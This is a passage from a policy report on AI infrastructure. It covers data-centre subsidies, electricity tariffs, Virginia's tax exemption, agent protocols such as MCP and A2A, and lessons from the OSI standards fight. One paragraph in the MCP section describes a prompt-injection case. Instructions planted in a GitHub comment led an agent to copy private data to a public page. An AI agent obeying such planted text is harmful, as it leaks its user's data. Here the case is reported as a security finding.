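The episode supports domestic access more clearly than public ownership. The White House cut off access to models, and a computer can replace them only if someone has a model to run on it. One British start-up, Cosine, is using Isambard-AI to train a model that banks could run on their own servers. India's rented chips are in Indian data centres, where a foreign government can't easily switch them off either. Most of the chips in both countries are American designs, so the US government could still block the next purchase.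 But a country that owns its accelerators would have a few years to find another supplier.

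## Data centres, power lines and public subsidies

Private companies own most of the chips that run AI, so their investors bear most of the loss if the chips lose value. The public shares the risk less visibly, through the taxes governments give up on equipment, the land they set aside for data centres and the loans they guarantee. Ordinary electricity customers also help pay for the power lines and power stations that serve data centres. Marciniak (2026) warns in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that such arrangements can pass losses to households while investors keep the gains.

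### How the public comes to share the risk

A sales-tax exemption costs a state money every time a company buys servers. Most states set no limit on the total, so it depends on how much the companies choose to buy.

Help with land and planning costs less but can displace other projects. In 2025 Britain began naming AI Growth Zones, where the government promises faster planning decisions and help with grid connections. The US Energy Department offered developers land at four of its sites. If a project fails, a government can reuse the land, but the electrical capacity may be harder to replace. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes west London, where data centres cluster along the M4 motorway. From 2022 some housing developers there learned that they might wait until 2037 for a grid connection. Grid capacity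 went to whoever applied first, though data centres were not the only cause of the delays.

When a government guarantees a loan, the lender charges less interest because taxpayers will repay the loan if the borrower can't. In October 2025 the Energy Department guaranteed $1.6 billion of borrowing by a subsidiary of the utility American Electric Power (AEP) to rebuild about 5,000 miles of transmission lines. If such a borrower had a 5% chance of default and the government recovered half the money after a default, the guarantee would cost taxpayers nothing if the borrower repaid and about $800 million if it defaulted, or $40 million on average.

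Electricity bills are probably the most important route for public subsidies. A regulated utility recovers the cost of its network from its customers, plus a permitted profit. If it builds a line for a data centre that then uses little power, the line costs the same and other customers pay a larger share. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) notes that all consumers have historically shared the cost of transmission upgrades, and cites an estimate of about $4 billion for 2024. WYSU (2026) reported that AEP had asked to raise bills in Ohio, largely to pay for new transmission.

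Who bears the financial risk of power stations depends on who owns them. In Virginia the main utility owns many of its own, so its customers pay for them much as they pay for lines. In Ohio and Texas, competing companies own the power stations, and their investors lose money if demand is lower than expected. Customers there still pay more when supply is short. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, holds auctions that pay power stations to be available when demand is high. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) reports that the market's independent monitor attributed 40% of the costs in the December 2025 auction to data centres due to open in 2027 and 2028.

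Bills can therefore rise even if data centres pay the full cost of serving them. In 2024 Virginia's legislative auditor, JLARC, found that data centres in the state were doing so, but it estimated that growth in demand could still add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040.

### How long each layer lasts

If AI moved to another design, a funder's loss would depend on which part of a data centre it had paid for. The service lives below are typical, but individual installations can differ by a decade or more.

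| Layer | Usual service life | Who else could use it |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips and servers | About 5 years | Other work that suits the same arithmetic |
| Chillers and cooling towers | 20–25 years | Any large building or factory on the site |
| Building | 30–40 years | Ordinary data storage and, after a refit, some industry |
| Substation | About 40 years | Any large electricity user nearby |
| Transmission line | 50 years or more | The whole region |
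| Gas power station | About 30 years | Any electricity customer |

The five-year figure for servers is an industry rule of thumb, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), which adds that more companies now keep equipment longer. US tax rules broadly match the rest of the table, assigning 30 years to power lines and substations, 28 to the most common kind of large gas plant and 39 to a commercial building.

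Most data centre investment goes into the shortest-lived parts. Of the $48.6 billion that operators reported investing in Virginia in the 2025 fiscal year, $33.2 billion, or 68%, was for equipment and software that qualified for the exemption. Land, site works and buildings accounted for about 30%.

The parts that suit only today's AI clusters are mostly inside the building. A rack of ordinary servers draws perhaps 10 kilowatts, while a rack of recent Nvidia chips draws about 120. Air can't carry away that much heat, so engineers pipe liquid to cold plates on the chips. They also fit heavier power supplies and stronger floors. A company that only stored files would not need most of this. The substation outside could equally well supply a steelworks or a depot for electric lorries.

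Location limits that flexibility. A power line to a rural site with one large customer is of little use if that customer leaves and nobody else there wants power. A utility can reduce the risk by building first where several kinds of customer are already waiting for capacity.

### An electricity tariff for data centres

AEP Ohio has one of the clearest rules on who pays for unused power lines. Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio's Landmark Data Center Tariff* recounts how it came about. Data centres in central Ohio drew about 100 megawatts in 2020 and 600 in 2024, and AEP Ohio had received inquiries for more than 30,000 megawatts. The company stopped signing new agreements there in March 2023 and proposed special terms for data centres in 2024. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) approved a version of them in July 2025. PUCO (2025) said that the terms protected other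 customers from paying for underused investments.

According to EPRI, the power industry's research institute, the regulator was persuaded that data centres carry risks common to their whole industry. This is a good reason to treat them differently. If one factory closes, other kinds usually carry on, but a fall in demand for AI could make many data centres cut back at once.

The terms are in the tariff book of AEP Ohio (2026). They apply to new data centres that reserve more than 25 megawatts. After a build-up period of at most four years, the customer pays for a minimum amount of capacity each month for eight more years, whether it uses the capacity or not. For a reservation of C megawatts, where C is above 75, the minimum is the smaller of

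57.5 + (C − 75) and 0.85 × C

AEP Ohio requires data centres above about 117 megawatts to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve. For smaller ones the minimum is between 60% and 85%. A company can't lower its minimum by splitting a project into several sites, because AEP Ohio counts related companies' new sites together. Other large businesses pay for at least 60%, normally with an initial contract of one year.

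Suppose a data centre reserves 200 megawatts and uses 60. The main transmission charge is $6.74 a month for each kilowatt billed. This covers only use of the network, because the data centre buys its electricity separately.

| Rule | Capacity billed | Monthly charge | Shortfall per year against full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 60 MW | $0.40 million | $11.3 million |
| Other large businesses (60%) | 120 MW | $0.81 million | $6.5 million |
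| New data centres (85%) | 170 MW | $1.15 million | $2.4 million |
| Full use | 200 MW | $1.35 million | None |

The lines cost about the same however much power the data centre uses, and AEP Ohio adjusts the charge periodically to recover its costs, so other customers cover most of the shortfall. Over the eight years after the build-up, the shortfall is about $91 million without a minimum, $52 million with the 60% rule and $19 million with the data-centre rule. The $52 million figure holds only if the customer stays, and after its first year it can normally leave at 30 days' notice.

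New data centres can't leave their contracts as easily. According to AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* page, a customer may pay a fee to leave starting five years after the build-up. The fee is 36 months of minimum charges, the same amount it would owe for the three years left on its contract, so leaving early saves it nothing. A customer that cancels before the power is connected must repay everything AEP Ohio spent on building for it. Companies without a strong credit rating and plenty of cash must also put up half of the total minimum charges in advance, which is about $75 million for the 200-megawatt site.

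Even so, the contract is much shorter than the life of the lines. If AEP Ohio writes off a line evenly over 40 years, 70% of the cost is still outstanding after 12 years. If a data centre pays every bill and then closes, the remaining cost falls on whoever uses the line next or, if nobody does, on everyone else. The tariff protects households better against one data centre failing early than against the whole industry no longer needing the lines after a decade.

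The rule also leaves out more than two thirds of the capacity AEP Ohio has promised, which remains under the old 60% minimum. Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) reports that the company signed contracts for 12,219 megawatts before the tariff took effect and 5,642 afterwards. If all the data centres used only 30% of their reservations, the older contracts would leave a gap of about $395 million a year at current rates and the newer ones about $68 million. Spread evenly over AEP Ohio's 1.5 million customers, that is $264 and $46 per customer.

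### Did the rule drive investment away?

Before the tariff, developers could request power at little cost, and many asked several utilities about the same project. AEP Ohio's queue was 38,000 megawatts in 2025. When the company began charging up to $100,000 for a study, developers paid for studies covering about 13,000 megawatts. After seeing the full terms, they signed up for 5,642 megawatts.

AEP Ohio presents this as evidence that the rule weeds out speculative projects. *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), from the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the rule risks driving investment to other states. The numbers fit both accounts, since a developer that didn't sign may have had no real project or may have taken a real one elsewhere. But the same gap appears across AEP's whole territory. In October 2025 the company had requests for 190 gigawatts and customer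 commitments for 24, according to S&P Global. That suggests most of the missing demand in Ohio was never firm.

AEP used a more doubtful method in the forecast it gave PJM in September 2025. AEP (2025) took the 13 gigawatts for which developers had paid for a study, multiplied it by 85% and entered 11.1 gigawatts of future demand. The 85% is a minimum payment, which is weak evidence of how much power a developer will use or whether it will sign a contract. Developers later signed contracts for about half of AEP's forecast. If grid planners build for the full forecast, electricity customers will pay for lines to serve demand that no developer has contracted for.

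The data centre industry objected that regulators should not single out one kind of customer. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others had proposed terms that would have applied to every electricity-intensive business. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association complained in *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) that AEP had offered no analysis to show that the minimums would protect other customers, and cited its expert's testimony that the tariff could cost customers several billion dollars. A utility earns a return on what it builds, so guaranteed payments could encourage it to build too much. The settlement partly addresses this by directing exit fees and seized collateral to the benefit of other customers, as Power Magazine reported, but it does not determine how much AEP should build.

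Other places divide the risk differently. Georgia lets its main utility charge customers above 100 megawatts for new power stations as well as lines, under contracts of up to 15 years. A 2025 Texas law requires users above 75 megawatts to contribute to connection costs and let the grid operator disconnect them in an emergency, which reduces the need for power stations that run only a few hours a year. Ireland, where data centres used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024, requires new ones to provide generation or storage matching the power they request. The developer owns the plant and takes the loss if demand falls.

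### Virginia's tax exemption

Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres, and its subsidy for them is unusually well documented. Legislators created a sales tax exemption in 2008 to help one rural county compete for an Apple data centre, according to Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd best* (2026). Apple chose North Carolina, and Virginia later extended the exemption to the whole state. Companies that promise enough investment and jobs pay no sales tax on servers, chillers or backup generators.

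In 2016 Virginia expected its data centre tax exemption to cost $56.6 million in the 2021 budget year, according to The Commonwealth Institute, an advocacy group that criticises the policy. In fiscal 2025 it cost $1.94 billion, about 34 times as much. JLARC's *Economic Development Incentives 2025* (2025) found that the exemption made up 53% of Virginia's spending on business incentives over a decade, even though reliable figures for the exemption covered only four of the ten years.

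JLARC also calculated that the state got back 48 cents in other taxes for each dollar of tax it gave up, compared with 17 cents for its other exemptions. The Department of Taxation calculated a return of $1.70 per dollar over five years, but that includes local taxes, and state taxes alone account for about 53 cents. By both calculations, the state gets back about half of the tax it gives up, while the counties that host data centres gain a great deal from property taxes.

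These ratios don't show whether the exemption pays for itself, because Virginia could have collected the missing tax only from data centres that would have come anyway. Let C be the tax given up, R the other state and local taxes the data centres generate, and b the share of the investment that came only because of the exemption. With the exemption, Virginia and its counties collect R. Without it they would collect all the taxes, but only on the investment that still came, or (1 − b)(R + C). The exemption pays for itself if

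b > C / (R + C)

For fiscal 2024 and 2025, C is $3.23 billion and R is $5.35 billion, so the state and counties together come out ahead if b exceeds about 38%. JLARC estimated b at 90% in 2019, which would give them a net gain of about $4.5 billion. The Department's report gives $1.25 billion because it also subtracts the uncollected tax from the revenue they received. If b were 60%, they would still gain about $1.9 billion, but at 30% they would lose about $0.7 billion.

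Ninety per cent is a high figure for a state with Virginia's dense fibre network and existing clusters, and nobody has tested it by removing the exemption. It also depends on other states, because a company will leave Virginia for a lower tax bill only if another state offers one. The Commonwealth Institute reports that Texas's governor has proposed ending that state's exemption. If several states ended their exemptions, each would have less need for one.

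The Department's estimate has other weaknesses. Operators report their own investment and jobs, and the state does not check them. The analysts also count existing jobs as saved because they assume a data centre might close if its owner did not replace the equipment. The job figures are hard to reconcile. JLARC credits the exemption with 84 jobs per million dollars, but the Department's own total of direct and indirect jobs for 2025 works out at 16 per million. Operators added 1,610 jobs of their own that year, or about $1.2 million of lost tax per job.

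Virginia's exemption covers any computer equipment, so it doesn't favour a particular kind of AI. But it also covers replacements, so the faster chips become obsolete, the more often companies buy new ones and the more tax the state gives up.

### How much power will AI need?

The case for building quickly is strong. American data centres used 76 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2018 and more than 200 in 2025, when they accounted for 4.8% of the national total. In 2025 the Texas grid operator forecast that AI and cryptocurrency would add 33 gigawatts of demand by 2031, more than a third of the grid's record demand at the time. Supply is growing much more slowly. PJM's demand forecast for 2028–29 rose by about 2 gigawatts, mostly because of data centres, but its July 2026 auction attracted only about half a gigawatt of new supply. Buyers of new gas turbines wait five to seven years.

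Crosier and colleagues modelled how this could affect Texas electricity prices. They assumed that each year data centres would add 6 gigawatts of demand and other demand, starting at 55 gigawatts, would grow by 3%. With no new supply, the average wholesale price doubles from $30 to $60 per megawatt-hour in ten years. Keeping the price steady would take nearly 8 gigawatts of new supply a year. But each new power station lowers the price the others receive, so private investors may stop building while demand is still growing.

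The first reason for caution is the pace of efficiency gains. Google reported that the energy its Gemini assistant needed for a typical text request fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025. Over roughly the same period, the amount of text its AI systems processed each month rose about fiftyfold. The two measures cover different services, but if both applied to all of them, total energy use would still have risen by half. Efficiency has not reduced demand so far, but it makes forecasts fragile, because a small change in the rate of efficiency gains or of usage growth over five years produces a very different total.

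Financing is a more immediate concern. Chip makers' shares lost about a quarter of their value in October and November 2026 as investors worried about whether AI spending would pay off. Reuters reported in late November that the Bank of England saw growing risks in the borrowing behind AI. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

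A fall in share prices can stop a half-financed data centre, even though it does not reduce anyone's use of AI. Ohio's rule partly addresses this risk by requiring collateral from companies with weaker credit, which are the most likely to run out of money. The richest companies are exempt, although AEP Ohio can reconsider if their finances change.

Both forecasts can be right about different years. Electricity is likely to be short for the rest of this decade because new supply takes so long to build, and some of that supply may arrive after demand has slowed. A power station ordered now may open in 2032, by which time the chips it was meant to power will probably have been replaced.

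### Fibre and chips

Optimists often answer that overbuilding does no lasting harm, and cite the telecom boom of the 1990s. Investment by publicly traded American telecom companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002, according to figures Marciniak cites. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt. Demand for data kept growing, and internet companies later used the fibre the bankrupt firms had laid.

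The history supports the claim about the fibre, though the claim may even overstate the original waste. The economist Christiaan Hogendorn found that carriers had often leased or swapped capacity on the same cables, so headline figures exaggerated how many competing networks they had physically built. But most of the people who paid for the fibre did not benefit from it. Global Crossing had listed assets of more than $22 billion before a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of it out of bankruptcy for $250 million.

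Old fibre stayed useful because engineers can send far more data through the same glass by replacing the lasers and receivers at each end. Those lasers and receivers soon became obsolete, as AI chips do, but most of the cost of a cable is in digging the trench. In a data centre, most of the money goes into the short-lived parts. About two thirds of data centre spending in Virginia went into equipment that companies expect to replace in about five years. If AI investment collapsed, the substations, lines and buildings would stay useful, as the glass did, while the chips would soon become obsolete.

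There are two reasons to expect a milder outcome this time. Profitable companies are paying for much of the construction, whereas many of the telecom firms were new and deep in debt. Cheap chips would also be useful for a few years to universities and small firms that can't afford them now.

Electricity customers are in a worse position than telecom investors were. When a telecom carrier went bankrupt, its lenders took their losses, and the next owner could price capacity based on what it had paid. A utility normally keeps an underused line on its books at the original cost, and its customers keep paying for it until the regulator decides otherwise.

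## Standards that let AI agents work together

A government can back a software standard without building anything, so a wrong choice leaves no idle substation. But as with vehicle radio, a company gains little from adopting the standard until others do too. This problem is starting to matter for AI agents. An agent that books a trip has to deal with an airline, a hotel and a bank, which may all use software from different suppliers.

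### One trip, message by message

Suppose Maria asks her AI assistant to book a flight to Lisbon and a hotel for less than €600. The companies involved have to agree on how an agent calls a tool, how it finds and instructs another agent, how it proves its identity and authority, and how it pays. Two open protocols cover most of the first two of these. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to connect agents to each other.

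The assistant first requests a list of tools from the airline's MCP server, the program through which the airline offers them. The reply gives each tool's name, a description in plain language and the inputs it needs. The language model behind the assistant picks the flight search, and the assistant sends a message whose core looks like this:

    {"method": "tools/call",
     "params": {"name": "search_flights",
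                "arguments": {"from": "MAD", "to": "LIS", "date": "2027-03-12"}}}

The server runs the search and returns a list of flights. Before it accepts a booking, the airline needs evidence that the assistant is acting for Maria. For this, MCP uses OAuth, the web standard behind many "log in with" buttons. Maria logs in on the airline's own page and approves a specific permission, such as booking flights. The airline then issues a token, a string of characters that stands for that permission, and the assistant attaches it to later calls. The assistant never sees her password, and the airline can cancel the token. If the fare is non-refundable, the server can request confirmation. The assistant then shows Maria the request and repeats the call with her answer attached.

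The hotel has its own agent. The assistant reads the hotel's agent card, a published description of what the agent can do and how to reach it, and sends the agent the task of finding two nights in a quiet room for under €250. The hotel's agent may take several minutes or send back a question before it makes an offer. The assistant does not need to know how the hotel's booking system works.

Google and PayPal are extending A2A with the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to handle the payment. Maria uses a cryptographic key to sign a record of the purchase and its price. The hotel and her bank can check the signature, so the hotel can't raise the price afterwards and the bank can tell whether she approved the purchase.

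| What the companies must agree | Main open standards | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How to call a tool | MCP | In wide use, with a new core since July |
| How to find and instruct an agent | A2A | First stable version in March |
| How to prove identity and authority | OAuth and related web standards | Established for one agent, unsettled for chains of agents |
| How to pay | AP2, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe | Overlapping designs |

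The standards are weakest at showing that an agent has authority to act for someone. If Maria's assistant passes the hotel search to a travel company's agent, which then contacts the hotel, the hotel receives a request from a program Maria has never heard of. It needs to know that she approved the purchase and that her €250 limit was passed on unchanged both times. According to WorkOS, a company that sells login software, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats such chains as an open question. Google listed agent identity and delegated authority among the standards still to come when it donated A2A in 2025. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, told NIST that agents need more detailed information from identity systems than most organisations' systems can yet provide.

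### Who runs the protocols

Neither company still owns its protocol. Google transferred A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, and IBM merged a rival protocol into it in August 2025. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. A2A moved there in August 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), so one organisation now hosts both A2A and MCP.

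Adoption figures are large but hard to interpret. The Model Context Protocol Blog (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main MCP software kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports a fourfold rise during the year. Automated systems download the same kit every time they rebuild a program, so there are far fewer users than downloads. As a better sign of real use, Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software, reports that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries its customers run each month.

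A2A's reach is usually measured by the number of organisations that support it. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) puts this at more than 150, up from about 100 in mid-2025, though support can mean as little as signing a press release. Huawei has gone further by using A2A to connect Celia, its phone assistant, to the agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to phone assistants in the same way.

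MCP has also changed a great deal. Until July 2026, the client and server opened with a handshake, and the server kept a record of the session. Later messages had to reach a machine that could read that record, which made large services awkward to run. Now every message carries all the information the server needs, so any machine can answer it. Developers had asked for the change, but it broke existing systems. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) describes the effect on advertising companies, which had ten weeks between the near-final text and the release. Breaking changes could previously arrive without warning, as the Agentic AI Foundation acknowledges, but the maintainers have now promised to keep features for at least twelve months after marking them for removal.

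The July release also closed a security hole. An attacker running one login server could trick an agent's software into handing over a code that another login server had issued. The software must now check which server issued a code before using it.

Other faults are harder to fix. In May 2025 researchers at the security company Invariant Labs planted instructions in a public comment on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. An agent connected to GitHub through MCP read the comment, treated the instructions as an order from its user and copied private data to a public page. Every message in the attack was valid, so a better message format would not have stopped it.

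### What public bodies have done

In February 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three aims: helping industry lead on standards, encouraging open-source protocols, and researching agent security and identity. By October the centre had changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which it uses in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

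NIST has not told anyone to use a particular protocol. In its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks companies what support they see for MCP. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* reports that NIST is considering MCP, OAuth and several other standards for a project that would demonstrate how agents can identify themselves and obtain permission. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 responses and that the project was still at the planning stage in November.

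The project also leaves out the hardest case, outside agents from untrusted sources, though NIST may add them later. It covers agents that an organisation runs or trusts, so it would be very useful to an airline that gives its own staff an agent but less useful to a hotel approached by Maria's assistant.

In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. These cover topics such as risk management and record-keeping, not the messages agents exchange. The European Commission has come closer to requiring interoperability through the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services the same access to Android features as its own Gemini assistant. The Act requires this access but does not prescribe an agent protocol.

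The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to take part in NIST's work early because the resulting standards may later influence procurement requirements. The US government has previously used its purchasing power to promote a network standard, which lost to a rival.

### The network standard Washington required

In the 1970s, computers from different makers could rarely exchange data. In 1977 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set up a committee to design a complete set of open protocols, called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). OSI's supporters wanted an alternative to IBM and the telephone monopolies. Meanwhile, the US Defense Department was paying a small group of researchers to develop TCP/IP, the protocols that now run the internet. On 1 January 1983 the department stopped supporting the older protocol on its research network, the ARPANET, so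 its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP to stay connected.

The Defense Department was now backing TCP/IP, while another part of the government, the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), promoted the incompatible OSI protocols. The two agencies asked the National Research Council to compare the designs. The National Research Council (1985) noted the incompatibility but expected commercial OSI products soon, and it advised the department to move to OSI.

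OSI products were slow to arrive. In June 1987 the trade press reported that the Corporation for Open Systems, which was set up to promote and test OSI, had chosen TCP/IP for its own office network because its computer supplier did not yet support OSI. *The NBS in Action*, from History of Computer Communications, also describes how 19 government organisations began drafting a purchasing rule in September 1986. The Commerce Department issued the rule in August 1988 as the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile, or GOSIP.

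From 15 August 1990, federal agencies had to specify OSI protocols when they bought network products. But NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) allowed them to buy other protocols as well, and the head of an agency could waive the requirement if it would harm the agency's work or cost too much. An agency could therefore buy OSI software to satisfy the rule and keep using TCP/IP.

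Many agencies did keep using TCP/IP. Bradner, an internet engineer, observed in *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* (1994) that it had continued to expand in government despite the rule. When NIST set up a review panel in 1993, the agency conceded that fewer products were on sale for OSI than for the internet protocols. The panel concluded that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs and that agencies should choose by cost, existing equipment and what the market offered. NASA's Milo Medin, a panel member, told internet engineers in March 1994 that convergence would come from "market forces, not Government fiat". Of the 81 comments on the draft, those from American organisations favoured the change two to one, while those from abroad opposed it three to one. Other governments had written similar rules and had reason to dislike the reversal.

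The requirement ended in May 1995. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) directed agencies to use open, voluntary standards, and listed the internet's engineers among the groups whose standards qualified. NIST had only a purchasing rule to rewrite, and it withdrew the requirement less than seven years after issuing it, about a third of the time the FCC took to give up on DSRC.

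### Why the internet's protocols won

IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*, by the historian Andrew Russell, puts much of the blame on OSI's committees. Anyone with an interest could take part, including IBM, whose representatives skilfully slowed the work. Computer engineers wanted to send each packet of data separately, and telephone engineers wanted something closer to a phone call. OSI included both designs, which made it larger and more complicated. Price mattered too, because companies could implement TCP/IP for free but had to buy OSI's standards from ISO on paper. TCP/IP was free partly because the Defense Department had paid to have it built into popular operating systems.

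Noel Chiappa, who worked on the internet's early protocols, thought this account gave too little weight to TCP/IP's head start. He argued that TCP/IP already had users, and a bigger network is more useful to join (Chiappa 2013, in *OSI*). The explanations are compatible, since TCP/IP got those users through free working software.

The government backed both TCP/IP, which the internet uses, and OSI, the standard that lost. It paid for TCP/IP, gave it away and, in 1983, required it on a network it controlled, where the software already worked. That requirement succeeded because adopting TCP/IP connected a contractor to everybody else on the network at once. The OSI rule applied to thousands of purchases by agencies with different needs, and suppliers had few OSI products to sell them.

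TCP/IP won, but its designers had not anticipated how many addresses the internet would need. In 1992 several leaders of the TCP/IP community suggested considering an OSI protocol to solve this, and its engineers revolted. They later designed their own replacement, IPv6, which carried only about 1% of internet traffic in 2013. An established standard can be very hard to improve, even when its own community agrees that it has a problem. Part of OSI survives in the certificates that prove a website's identity, which use X.509, a format that came out of the OSI work on directories.

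### Translating between protocols

Governments would worry less about picking the wrong protocol if a translator could connect competing ones. In the 1980s, the Bureau of Standards built a gateway that converted between TCP/IP and OSI as far as their differences allowed. One of its engineers said the gateway was meant to nudge TCP/IP users towards OSI, but it may also have made it easier for them to keep using TCP/IP.

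Translating between standards is much easier for agents than it was for vehicle radios, where a device needs both kinds of radio to pass messages between them. Agents communicate over the ordinary internet, so a translator can be a program running anywhere. For example, it could present the hotel's A2A agent to Maria's assistant as an MCP tool and convert each message. The conversion takes milliseconds, while the model may take several seconds to respond.

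Common protocols still save a lot of work. Connecting 10 assistants to 500 services individually takes 5,000 custom connectors. With one protocol, each of the 510 programs implements it once. Two protocols need one translator between them, but five need ten to cover every pair. Each translator has to be checked whenever either of its protocols changes, and MCP alone has had five releases.

Small translation errors also add up. Suppose a translator gets 1% of messages wrong, perhaps because one protocol has no equivalent for the other's "free cancellation" condition. A booking that takes 20 messages then goes through correctly in only 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of cases. Translation also tends to drop features that exist in only one protocol, so users of both are left with what the two have in common.

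Security is probably the biggest drawback of using translators. A digital signature covers an exact message, so if a translator rewrites Maria's signed payment record into another format, her signature no longer matches. The translator can pass along the original, but then the hotel's software has to understand the original format, which the translator was supposed to make unnecessary. If the translator signs the new version itself, everyone has to trust the translator. It may also hold the tokens of thousands of users, which makes it an attractive target. These problems matter little for looking up train times, but they make a common standard considerably more valuable for payments and medical records.

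Agents also have a fallback that computers in 1988 lacked. A capable model can read a service's documentation and write the code to connect to it, or operate an ordinary website by reading the page and clicking. These methods are slower and fail more often than a proper protocol, but they make a company less likely to be completely cut off if it chooses the wrong protocol.

### Requiring a protocol now or waiting

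If governments wait to require a standard, one company's private interface may become so common that nobody can leave it, and the company can then charge for access or favour its own services. OSI's supporters made this argument about IBM, and it is the best one for an early requirement. Medin himself thought the real enemy had been proprietary systems rather than OSI. A large public buyer might prevent this kind of lock-in by insisting on an open protocol before the market settles.

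At present, though, the leading protocols for tools and for agents are both open, and competitors such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon support them. The danger that an early rule would guard against has mostly not appeared in that part of the market, but it still could. iTnews' *Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft to make AI agents interoperable* reports that the three companies are forming their own consortium, which might build on the existing protocols or compete with them.

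An early rule would also have become outdated quickly. GOSIP's new protocols became compulsory about 18 months after NIST issued them. If NIST had adopted the March 2025 version of MCP on that timetable, agencies would have had to start buying it around September 2026, three releases later and just after the maintainers had removed its sessions. A rule could refer to "the current version" instead, but then a private foundation could change a public requirement at any time.

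The case for early public action is stronger for identity. Whichever protocol wins, a hotel will need to check whose agent it is dealing with and what the agent may do, and the basic web standards are already mature. NIST could also pay for tests in which competing suppliers' products complete a task together. The 1994 panel saw no general need for the government to test whether products conform to their specifications, but thought testing whether they work together could be worthwhile in some cases. MCP's maintainers already run conformance tests, so public money would add more by testing combinations that no single company has a reason to check, such as one supplier's assistant with another's payment service.

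These standards do not oblige a company to let other people's agents use its services. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 to stop its shopping agent from using customers' Amazon accounts. Amazon argued that the agent disguised itself as an ordinary browser, while Perplexity argued that customers were entitled to choose their own assistant. A common protocol would have made the agent easier to identify, but Amazon could still have refused it.

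Only a rule about access settles that kind of dispute, and the rule doesn't have to name a protocol. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires WhatsApp to connect with other messaging services that ask, using terms and an interface that its owner, Meta, publishes. In November 2025 Meta announced the first two services, BirdyChat and Haiket, both little known. The rule gave small companies access to WhatsApp, but they had to use the dominant firm's interface, and Europeans have so far had little reason to switch to them.

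## How to decide between committing, piloting and waiting

A government choosing a supercomputer, a power line or a software protocol can commit now, pay for a pilot, or wait. The usual test of a public project is whether its expected benefits exceed its cost. When a government can't recover the money and could build later, this test leads it to build too early.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) shows why waiting can be worth more than building now, using the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. The firm loses a year of sales by waiting,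 but it avoids building a factory if the price falls to $50.

*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) sets out the full theory. It compares the opportunity to build with a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but no duty, to buy a share later at a fixed price. Economists call this opportunity a real option. A firm that builds gives up its option, so the option's value is part of the cost of building. In the widget example, the full cost of building now is $800 plus the option's value of $386, which is more than the factory is worth. *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sødal, 1997) describes the choice of when to invest as a trade-off between a larger net benefit and an earlier one.

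### One facility, three plans

Suppose a government is considering a facility for one particular AI design. It costs 100, in millions of pounds or any other unit. If the design wins, the facility will be worth 180 to the public, and if another design wins, 30. The government puts the chance of winning at 60% and discounts next year's money at 5%. Building now is worth

0.6 × 180 + 0.4 × 30 − 100 = 20

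If the government waits a year, sees which design has won and builds only if it is this one, the plan is worth

0.6 × (180 − 100) / 1.05 ≈ 45.7

The project passes the usual test, but waiting is worth more than twice as much as building now, because the government avoids a 40% chance of paying 100 for something worth 30. Building now would match waiting only if the government were about 95% sure of the design or the cost fell to 40.

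These results depend on assumptions that a real project may not meet. One is that the facility costs the same next year and lasts just as long whenever it opens, so waiting only postpones the benefits. If a year without the facility caused the public more than 25.7 in additional losses, building now would be better. Such losses can be large, as they were for the Wi-Fi users who could not use the idle vehicle band. Another assumption is that the government judges each plan by its average result. If it particularly feared a loss of 70, it would have even more reason to wait.

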